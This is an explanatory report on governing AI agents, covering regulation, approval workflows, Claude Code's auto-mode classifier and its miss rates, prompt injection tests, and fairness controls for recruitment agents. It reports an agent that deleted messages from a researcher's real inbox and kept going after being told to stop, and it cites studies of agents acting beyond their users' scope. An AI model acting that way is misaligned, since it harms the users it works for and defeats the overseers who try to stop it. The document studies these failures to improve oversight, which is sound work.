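The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold or put into use. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about people's credit. These rules would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not the invoice agent, because the Act does not list matching suppliers' invoices as a high-risk use.

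A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider, usually the developer, didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined the changes in advance, had them assessed and described them in the technical documentation. These systems must also have safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs are used for later learning.

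A provider could thus plan for a recruitment agent to update its list of equivalent job titles every month. Planning for an agent that writes whatever skills it finds useful would be harder, because nobody can describe those skills beforehand. The provider could only limit what the skills may affect and specify how it will test them.

The Act also covers changes by the deployer. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk agent takes on the provider's duties. So does one that starts using a general office agent to choose between applicants, even if it hasn't altered the software. For retraining a general-purpose model, the European Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold that few deployers will come close to. A company counts as the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

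The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

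The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In its guidance on AI, the FDA expects such a plan to have three parts. The first describes the planned changes, for example retraining a program that reads X-rays so that it works with a new type of scanner. The second sets out the data, tests and acceptance limits the manufacturer will use, and the third assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan may still need one.

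A company can use the same idea where no law requires it. The accounts department's plan might let the invoice agent add a billing habit for one supplier without approval, if a test on 300 relevant past bills shows no errors and the agent can't change bank details or limits. The rule about paying every bill with a delivery charge affects all suppliers, so it would fall outside the plan and a person would review it.

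## Who approves an agent's actions, and does approval catch mistakes?

Many of the limits on the invoice agent refer decisions to a clerk, who receives bills above €2,000, invoices that don't match an order and requests to widen a rule. These limits protect the company only if the clerk notices when something is wrong and has the authority to refuse.

### Owners, approvals, logs and the power to stop

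An agent's owner is the person who answers for it. For its report-drafting agent, PwC Singapore names an owner and gives other tasks to three other groups, according to IMDA:

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms that the agent serves a legitimate business need, answers for its responsible use and makes sure that people oversee it |
| Technology risk team | Assesses risks and advises on controls over tools, access rights and data sources |
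| AI Factory, the development team | Builds and maintains the agent, watches for changes in the model and manages updates |
| Users with subject expertise | Check each draft for accuracy and completeness, and approve it before anyone relies on it |

With this division, users don't have to notice that the model has changed, which would be hard to do from the drafts alone. The risk team only advises, so the owner keeps final responsibility. For the invoice agent, the owner could be the head of accounts, and the clerk would be in the same position as PwC's users.

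The owner has to decide which actions need approval before the agent takes them. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as sending messages or making payments. It also recommends approval when an agent does something unusual, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Dayos's tiers apply the same idea to whole types of ticket.

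CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent built and its engineers use, comes with these default rules:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files | No approval |
| Changing files | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Running shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) | Approval, which then lasts permanently for that project or command |
| Fetching something from the internet | Approval |
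| Using outside tools through MCP | Rules that allow, ask or refuse, plus a trust check when someone connects a new server |

Permission to run a command lasts longer than permission to edit a file, although a command can do far more damage. CodeBuddy partly compensates by checking for commands that resemble an approved one but do something extra. For example, if a developer has approved a command that downloads a web page, and the agent later proposes the same download followed by an instruction to write a file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. It also explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. This helps an approver acting in good faith, but if the agent's own model writes the explanation, an attacker who misleads the model may also influence the explanation.

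Logs let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what happened. For a payment of €1,450 to supplier 118, the log should identify the bill, the purchase order, the notes the agent retrieved and the version of the agent. It should also record who approved the payment, what that person saw on the screen and what the payment system then did. What the person saw and what the system did can differ. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the software executes a different action from the one the user approved. The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for these records, because it may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

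Someone also needs the power to stop the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. A stop button should therefore work outside the model, by cancelling the agent's credentials or closing the gateway. In the accounts department, the clerk on duty should be able to pause payments without asking anyone, while restarting them could require the owner.

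### What happens when people approve every step

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) makes most of these decisions. Anthropic explains why it made the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

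Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. When Claude Code presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them, so people evidently do object when they have something they can read and disagree with.

To find out whether approval catches real danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier:

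| | Testers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Blocked although the other allowed it | 6 | 800 |
| Change over a session | From about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts | None |

A human check adds little if the person approves almost everything. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding them as a second check after the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

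The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command couldn't harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, although not on what, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and the published results don't include how many safe commands either side blocked in the experiment. The fall over long sessions is probably the finding that applies best to other workplaces, because it comes from comparing testers under the same conditions.

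Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It says that auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption and that customers who adopt it ship about 25% more code changes. The gap is large enough that people are unlikely to have really done better than the classifier in this test, but Anthropic chose the test and the commands.

The other evidence in the announcement is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic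 strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so most of the resistance comes from the models rather than from auto mode.

In March 2026, Anthropic had published less flattering error rates in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a two-stage classifier. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage reasons about those actions. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

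In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that people review changes to those systems themselves.

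Independent testing can produce much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the automatic checkers of three coding agents, including Claude Code, approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the permitted scope, but far fewer once the request stated that scope. A deployer should therefore write down which suppliers or files an agent may act on, whether a person or a classifier checks its actions.

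### Why attentive reviewers also miss mistakes

Approval can fail because users tire of prompts or because the prompts contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

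*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that a reviewer may also need information that isn't in the proposed action. If the invoice agent asks a clerk to approve the €1,566 charge with the false price rise, the supplier and the amount both look normal. The clerk can see the problem only if the screen also shows that the order price was €1,450 and that the only evidence for the rise is an email from the supplier.

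Showing approvers more text doesn't ensure that they catch mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work from a long display of its steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors with large effects. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification from the approver when the risk is high.

Yan tested approval with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model passed to them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information,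 deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Time spent, including writing rules | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model decides what to pass on | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least, mainly because they avoided deciding in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the software showed them. Some of them joined the study after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Still, it suggests that an organisation gains little from a rule that only postpones a decision to a busier moment.

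The first group blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they had only 18 prompts, all in plain language. But the actions were also easier to judge. Some of the actions Yan counted as overreach may have been welcome. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven approved a public post about the user's trip.

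Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether their review has worked. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 75.9% of users said they checked an agent's work, but only 24% noticed the security warning at the start. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made a test fail, but when faulty code passed the tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could never have revealed it, and others saw evidence of the fault and misread it. A deployer may therefore gain more from software that makes discrepancies visible, for example by underlining a price difference in red, than from telling reviewers to be careful.

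### How developers oversee agents at work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for professional work, most of them daily. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits and standing instructions before a task, working out a plan with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

The developers rarely watched the agents work. Most put their effort into planning, for example by dividing a job into small pieces that they could test separately, and into reviewing the result. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size. Each time an agent corrected a mistake, the developer had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

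The developers coped with four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some developers did read every line when the software was important. But the shortcuts fail in predictable ways. The silent faults in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had passed their tests, so a developer who relied on test results would have accepted them. Reviewers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects skip the check where they are least able to notice a mistake.

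Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to review the result instead of watching the agent work. Agents that work for hours produce much more to review at the end, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### How to use a clerk's time

The invoice agent now has a higher daily ceiling and proposes 1,000 payments a day. If a clerk spends 20 seconds approving each one, the work takes about five and a half hours. That leaves little time to phone a supplier or look up a contract, and by the afternoon the clerk will have answered hundreds of prompts.

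Suppose 900 of the payments average €300 and 100 are above €2,000, with an average of €4,000. One payment in a hundred is wrong, so on a typical day there are nine small errors and one large one, worth €6,700 together. Assume that a clerk who spends 20 seconds catches 14% of errors, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, and one who spends two minutes catches 80%. The second rate is a guess, and the first comes from a different kind of work. The company could then compare three arrangements:

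| Arrangement | Clerk's time | Errors caught per day, on average | Value of those errors | When the clerk catches them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 1,000 at 20 seconds each | 5 h 33 min | 1.4 | €938 | Before payment |
| Approve the 100 above €2,000 at two minutes each | 3 h 20 min | 0.8 | €3,200 | Before payment |
| Audit a random 100 afterwards at two minutes each | 3 h 20 min | 0.8 | €536 | After payment |

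Requiring approval for every action catches the most errors, but using the threshold protects more than three times as much money and takes less time. For approval of every action to protect as much money as the threshold does, the clerk would have to catch about 48% of errors at 20 seconds per action, rather than 14%.

The threshold leaves all 900 smaller payments unchecked, and a dishonest supplier who knows about it can keep each bill below €2,000. An audit covers payments of every size. It doesn't prevent wrong payments by itself, and while an honest supplier will usually refund a double payment, a fraudster won't. It is most useful for finding errors that recur. If a faulty rule causes ten wrong payments every day, the audit has about a 57% chance of finding at least one on the first day and about a 98% chance within five days. The owner can then correct the rule, which prevents the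 errors it would have caused later.

The company can combine the two. Checking the 100 large payments and auditing 60 small ones would take five hours and 20 minutes, still less than approving every payment. Software can also pick out payments that are unusual for a supplier, so the clerk spends more of that time on likely errors.

### Does an approver make someone accountable?

Organisations also use approval to make sure a person answers for each decision. If every payment carries the clerk's name, the organisation can easily find out who approved a forged bill, but the clerk didn't choose the agent, the screen or the workload.

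*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the position such a person may end up in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had let a known problem with clogged filters continue. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of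 their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and they failed to recover from a stall. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of that type.

Elish chose the cases to illustrate a pattern, not to measure how common it is. They concern public blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Elish doesn't claim that the operators and pilots made no mistakes, or that people in their position always get the blame. In the 1980s, for example, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The manufacturer got the blame, because the operators couldn't have known and months of inquiry had preceded the publicity.

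Having a person in the loop may not be enough to make someone accountable. A clerk who approves an agent's actions can fairly answer for a decision only if they have the relevant information, enough time and a real power to refuse. The agent's owner decides whether the clerk has these, and should answer for that. A log that records only "approved, 14:07" leaves out the owner's part. A fairer log would also record how many approvals the clerk had already given that day and what the screen showed.

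Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem gets worse with time, because people who supervise automation lose practice in the work they are supposed to judge. They recommend that deployers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. To stay in practice, a clerk might match some invoices by hand every week. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test these remedies on agents.

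IMDA suggests checking whether oversight still works by measuring the override rate, which is the share of the agent's actions that people reject or change, and how long people take to respond. A low override rate or very quick responses may be signs that people are approving actions without properly checking them.

Both measures are easy to misread. If 1% of payments are wrong, a perfect clerk rejects ten out of 1,000, but a clerk who rejects ten at random has the same rejection rate. Response times can reveal the worst cases, since someone who approves 1,000 payments in an hour spends an average of 3.6 seconds on each. But a slow answer doesn't prove that the clerk checked carefully, because they may have been on the phone. The company can learn more by copying the method from Anthropic's experiment. It can add a few invented bills with known errors to the queue, make sure the payment system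 can't pay them, and count how many the clerk catches. If the clerk catches a smaller share in the afternoon, the owner should reduce the workload before blaming the clerk.

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. IMDA recommends refusing by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Similarly, after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if it is running where it can't ask anyone.

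For the invoice agent, refusal by default means a payment waits while the clerk is ill. Suppliers may then charge late fees, and colleagues may ask for a rule that approves payments automatically after a day. That rule would remove the check whenever the department is short of staff, and a fraudster could exploit it by sending bills during the holidays. The owner should instead name a deputy who has the same information and the same power to refuse.

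## How are ethical principles turned into controls on an agent?

Many organisations that run agents have a code of ethics that commits them to fairness, privacy and accountability. Software can't enforce these commitments as written. Someone first has to decide what each one means for a particular agent, then choose settings that carry it out and check that those settings work.

### The principles that most codes share

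Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments, professional bodies and other organisations. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility and accountability (60), and privacy (47). Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34. Autonomy here means people's freedom to decide for themselves, not an agent's freedom to choose its own steps.

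The documents agreed much less on what the principles mean. They rarely defined accountability, and they variously assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some documents treated fairness as preventing bias, while others included a right to challenge a decision or fair access to the benefits of AI. The proposed remedies depended partly on who wrote the document. To make AI more transparent, data protection authorities and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mostly from companies.

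The review predates today's agents, so its counts may not match current codes. But in 2026 IMDA still thought that principles such as transparency, accountability and fairness "need to be translated in practice for agents".

### From a value to a setting that someone can test

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a values hierarchy, which translates values into design requirements across three levels. The top level is a value, such as privacy. The middle level contains norms, which state what respecting the value involves in a given situation. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough to guide an engineer. A norm should be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value, so a norm that covers only passwords would be too narrow for privacy.

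Before writing any norms, the designers have to settle what they mean by the value. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and shows that they lead to different designs for a health app. They would also lead to different designs for a recruitment agent that reads an application in which someone mentions an illness:

| Conception of privacy | Requirement for the agent | Possible setting |
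|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: other people don't know the information | Use as little personal information as possible | Software removes health details before the agent reads the application |
| Control: people decide who gets their information | Let applicants choose what to share, and change their minds | A consent screen, and a database that records each choice |
| Contextual integrity: information goes only where it is appropriate in that context | Let occupational health staff see the details, but not the hiring manager | A rule that blocks health details from reaching the hiring manager |

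Van de Poel's hierarchy stops at requirements and leaves testing to a later phase. For an agent, it is useful to add a setting and a test. The setting is the exact rule, permission or number in the software that carries out the requirement. The test shows whether the setting has the intended effect, including when people use the agent in unexpected ways.

Organisations can also work backwards from an existing control to the principle behind it. For example, the accounts department may have a rule that a clerk must approve payments above €2,000. If the rule is meant to prevent large losses, the department can raise the limit when errors become rare. But if it is meant to ensure that a person is accountable for every large payment, a low error rate is no reason to raise the limit.

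According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), software can enforce a norm while the agent runs if someone can write it as a crisp rule and applying it takes little social or ethical judgement. "No payment without a recorded approver" meets both conditions. A person has to apply a norm such as "treat suppliers reasonably", which meets neither. The paper also distinguishes a control, such as an approval rule, from the evidence that it worked, such as a log entry showing that the rule stopped a payment.

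The people who choose a norm often can't read the code that implements it. IMDA reports that Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a partial remedy. Employees describe an agent's job in plain language, and the software drafts a step-by-step specification that domain experts and compliance officers can read and correct. The software turns the specification into code once the user confirms it.

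### Accountability for the invoice agent

For the invoice agent, the chain from accountability to a test might look like this:

| Step | What the company decides | What the principle leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Accountability | Who has to answer, and to whom |
| Norm | The head of accounts can explain any payment or refusal to an auditor or to the supplier concerned, and can correct mistakes | Whether suppliers are entitled to an explanation |
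| Requirement | Staff can reconstruct each decision, and suppliers can reach a person | How much detail to keep, and for how long |
| Setting | The gateway makes no payment until the log has stored the bill, the order, the agent's version, the owner and any approver; every refusal gives a phone number | What happens when the log isn't working |
| Test | Each month, an auditor reconstructs 20 random decisions from the log alone and calls the phone number | How many failures are acceptable |

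The choice of controls depends most on the norm, which sets out whom the company must answer to. If it only had to answer to its auditors, a good log would be almost enough. But a supplier whose bill the agent has wrongly refused can't see the log, and needs a reason for the refusal and someone to complain to. IMDA recommends giving people who deal with an agent a human to contact if they are dissatisfied with a decision. A company that provides no such contact could still truthfully say that it keeps complete records.

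If the gateway stops payments whenever the log fails, the company will sometimes pay honest suppliers late. If payments continue, nobody may be able to explain a wrong payment. A department that pays small firms might set the gateway to allow payments below €500 during a failure and reconstruct the records afterwards, while one that has recently suffered a fraud might stop all payments.

The number of decisions to check is also a choice. Even if the auditor reconstructs all 20 sampled decisions, up to 14% of the month's decisions could still be impossible to reconstruct. As with the replayed invoices, lowering that limit to about 1% takes about 300 checks.

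### Fairness for a recruitment agent

X0PA, a company that sells recruitment software, uses agents to match applicants to jobs, rank them and help with interviews. According to IMDA, recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions at two checkpoints, shortlisting and final selection. The agents give a score and the reasons for each ranking, and users can override them. X0PA also trains users to recognise likely mistakes. The agents may misread an unusual career path, for example, or judge applicants with little recorded history less reliably.

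These checkpoints are settings, and an employer that uses such an agent still has to decide which norm they serve. The norm could be that equally qualified people should have the same chance of reaching the shortlist, or that the agent should recommend the same share of applicants from every group. These two norms can conflict. Suppose half of the applicants from one region hold a licence that the job requires, but only a quarter of those from another region do. An agent that recommends 60% of the licence holders from each region satisfies the first norm but breaks the second, because it recommends 30% of all applicants from the first region and 15% from the second.

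If the employer chooses the first norm, the agent should not know an applicant's sex, but withholding it isn't enough. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, explain why with an invented example of a tax office that trains a system to select tax returns for closer inspection. The designers can remove ethnicity from the data, but postal codes may still reveal it. Even without such stand-ins, the system can learn bias from officials' past decisions, or develop a bias that nobody foresaw and that inspecting the system may not reveal.

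The same can happen in recruitment. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the two groups are equally well qualified. The agent doesn't know anyone's sex, but it recommends 50% of applicants with an unbroken career and only 20% of those with a gap. More of the women have gaps:

| | No career gap: applicants → recommended | Career gap: applicants → recommended | Share recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
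| Men | 180 → 90 | 20 → 4 | 94 of 200 (47%) |
| Women | 120 → 60 | 80 → 16 | 76 of 200 (38%) |

A common rule of thumb in US employment practice flags a selection process if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Here the women's rate is 81% of the men's, so the agent passes, although it has recommended 18 fewer women from an equally qualified group. The employer could easily find the problem by giving the agent pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career gap and comparing the results. Someone would still have to decide whether a gap matters for the job, since recent practice is more important in some jobs than in others.

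The shortlisting checkpoint helps only if the recruiter looks beyond the agent's recommendations. If the recruiter reads just the 170 recommended applications, the agent has in effect rejected the other 230 people by itself. The employer could set the software to add 20 random applications from those 230 to the recruiter's list, without showing the agent's scores. If the recruiter shortlists many of these 20, the agent is overlooking good applicants.

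The checkpoint at final selection can't correct this, because the people making that decision never see the rejected applicants. Women make up 45% of the 170 applicants the agent recommended, so even a perfectly fair choice among them would, on average, preserve the imbalance.

X0PA can also use recruiters' overrides and feedback to improve its system. This may correct the agent's mistakes, but may also teach it the recruiters' own preferences. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want designers to release such systems in steps and monitor them throughout their use. The employer should repeat its fairness tests whenever the agent has learned from feedback, as it would after any other change.

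### When two requirements conflict

To compare results for men and women, the employer has to know each applicant's gender, but a strict privacy requirement may prevent it from collecting that information. Jobin and colleagues noticed a similar conflict in the guidelines they reviewed. Some called for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while others wanted people to have more control over their data.

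Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with conflicting values, and each would lead to a different design here:

- The employer can put both values on one scale and look for the best overall result. It would then have to say how much privacy a given improvement in fairness is worth.
- It can set a minimum for each value, for example by collecting applicants' sex only for a sample just large enough to reveal a serious difference.
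- It can specify one of the values differently. If privacy means contextual integrity rather than secrecy, a separate testing team may hold the information as long as neither the agent nor the recruiters can see it.
- It can look for a new design that avoids the conflict, such as testing the agent with invented CVs.

Invented CVs don't require any real applicant's data, but they may not resemble the applications the agent receives. Using real applicants' data that is stored separately gives more realistic results, but it depends on access controls that work. An employer could use invented CVs before launch and the separately stored data afterwards, where the law allows it.

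Conflicts can arise between the people involved as well as between values. An employer may want a shortlist quickly, while applicants want someone to read what they wrote. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may mostly reflect the views of those with the most power. Applicants are rarely present when an employer sets up an agent, so the employer has to seek their views on what is fair.

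### Which controls serve which principles

The table below rates the controls that deployers commonly use, assuming that each control works as intended and that the agent cannot bypass it.

| Principle | Controls that serve it | How far they serve it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Withheld fields, permission checks at retrieval, rules on data flows, expiry dates, deletion | Fully for keeping a field secret from the model; partly for the rest | Software can withhold a field completely, but the agent may infer its contents or misuse data it is allowed to read |
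| Accountability | Agent identities, named owners, logs, approvals | Partly | Records show who approved what, but someone still has to demand an explanation and correct the mistake |
| Transparency | Logs, notices, factsheets, explanations of recommendations | Partly | A log of actions can be exact, but a model's explanation may not give its real reasons, and outsiders rarely see the log |
| Avoidance of harm | Limits on tools, spending ceilings, sandboxes, approvals, rollback | Fully for harms that an exact rule can describe; partly for the rest | A gateway can stop every payment above a ceiling, but not every wrong payment below it |
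| Fairness | Withheld fields, comparisons between groups, human checkpoints | Partly | Tests can reveal a difference, but people have to decide whether it is unfair |
| Human autonomy | Approvals, stop buttons, consent settings | Hardly at all | These mostly give choices to the deployer's staff and users, not to the people an agent makes decisions about |

Many of the controls come from computer security, so it isn't surprising that they work best against harms that someone can specify. They protect human autonomy least well, because the person who can approve or stop an action is usually an employee of the organisation using the agent. IMDA suggests letting users set some of their own approval limits where appropriate. That helps someone whose assistant is about to buy a plane ticket, but not a job applicant, who has no agent to set limits for and may not be able to avoid the employer's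 agent.

Transparency controls can inform an agent's users while the people it assesses may see nothing. Workday sells software for managing staff and finances, and users of its recruiting agent get factsheets on what the agent can and can't do. For example, it can compare candidates with a job's requirements but can't make hiring decisions. Each recommendation comes with the data the agent considered, the main factors and any uncertainties. Recruiters can use this information to check the recommendation, but rejected candidates see it only if a recruiter shares it.

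### How published frameworks make the link

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, knew of no other formal governance framework specifically for agents at the time. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It groups an organisation's tasks into four dimensions:

1. **Assess and bound the risks.** The organisation considers how much harm a failure could do and how likely it is, then limits the agent's tools, data and autonomy. It also has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
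2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It divides responsibilities among its own teams and outside suppliers, and makes sure that human oversight stays effective.
3. **Use technical controls and processes.** It builds in safeguards, tests the agent before launch, releases it gradually and monitors it.
4. **Enable users to act responsibly.** It tells people that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent may do and how it uses their data. It also trains employees who work with agents, so that they can supervise them and keep their own basic skills.

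These dimensions are organised around the work of deploying an agent rather than around the principles. Accountability is a dimension and transparency is a large part of the fourth, but fairness is neither a dimension nor a large part of one. IMDA lists biased or unfair actions, such as favouring certain suppliers or job applicants, among five kinds of harm, but none of its sample controls for agents specifically targets bias. The four kinds of agent test it suggests cover completing tasks, following policies, using tools correctly and handling errors. An organisation that starts from fairness therefore has to work out most of the chain itself, and X0PA's checkpoints are one example.

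Two IBM consultants give more detail on fairness. Koumpan and Dimpi (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Operations*, set out eight principles:

- transparency and explainability
- ethics and regulatory compliance
- security and privacy
- observability, meaning a full record of what each agent did and why
- common standards for communication between agents
- control over changes to models
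- limits on autonomy, with human approval
- continuous monitoring

Only the first three name values of the kind found in ethics codes. The others are mostly means of achieving them.

Koumpan and Dimpi illustrate the principles with a recruitment assistant. It may schedule interviews by itself, but a recruiter reviews its summaries of interview feedback and a person decides on job offers. They also want a human check before any decision that goes against a candidate. To detect bias, the employer audits the data, tests whether the model affects protected groups differently, and monitors decisions once the agent is in use. Nobody may approve the launch without documented figures from the bias tests. Koumpan and Dimpi don't say how large a difference between groups should prevent a launch, so the employer must choose a threshold, such as the four-fifths rule.

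Their plan for releasing an agent could help with this. The agent first runs in "shadow mode", in which software records the actions it would take without carrying them out. The employer could use this phase to compare results for different groups before the agent affects any applicant.

Like IMDA, Koumpan and Dimpi base accountability first on a separate identity for each agent, but they consider that identity the foundation of all the other controls. They also want each action to be traceable, through any sub-agents, to the person who authorised the work.

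In *Governance- and Security-by-Design*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Joshi and Shukla propose assigning ethical principles to additional agents. They argue that outside reviewers can't keep up with agents that make thousands of decisions, so they would build supervision into the system. Seven kinds of governance agent would work alongside the agents that do the tasks. For example, a fairness auditor would look for discriminatory patterns, and a transparency agent would write explanations and flag reasoning that a person should review. A coordinator would resolve conflicts between the governance agents, which could block an action, ask a person or shut the system down.

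Assigning each principle to a component doesn't settle what the principle means. Someone still has to specify which differences the fairness auditor should count as discrimination. Joshi and Shukla also acknowledge that they haven't established how well the governance agents resist manipulation and have no principled way to resolve conflicts between fairness, transparency, security and performance.

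### Which of these frameworks anyone has tested

Koumpan and Dimpi report no test of IBM's principles, which draw on the experience of the company's consulting teams. Joshi and Shukla report the most ambitious results, from three deployments with unnamed partners in medical diagnosis, financial risk and legal documents. They found on average 40% fewer safety incidents than with traditional outside monitoring. The system intervened in 2.4% of decisions and detected problems 4.7 days earlier.

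The main results are percentages, without the number of incidents. A 40% reduction could mean three incidents instead of five, which could easily happen by chance, or 300 instead of 500, which would be strong evidence. The longest deployment lasted six months.

Joshi and Shukla's controlled experiments mainly tested the security of code written by GPT-4, an older model. When they asked for efficient code, 42.7% of it had memory-safety faults, and their governance system reduced this to 14.4%. These results support using specialised checkers for known kinds of fault. The experiments didn't measure whether the fairness auditor makes decisions fairer or whether the transparency agent gives accurate explanations.

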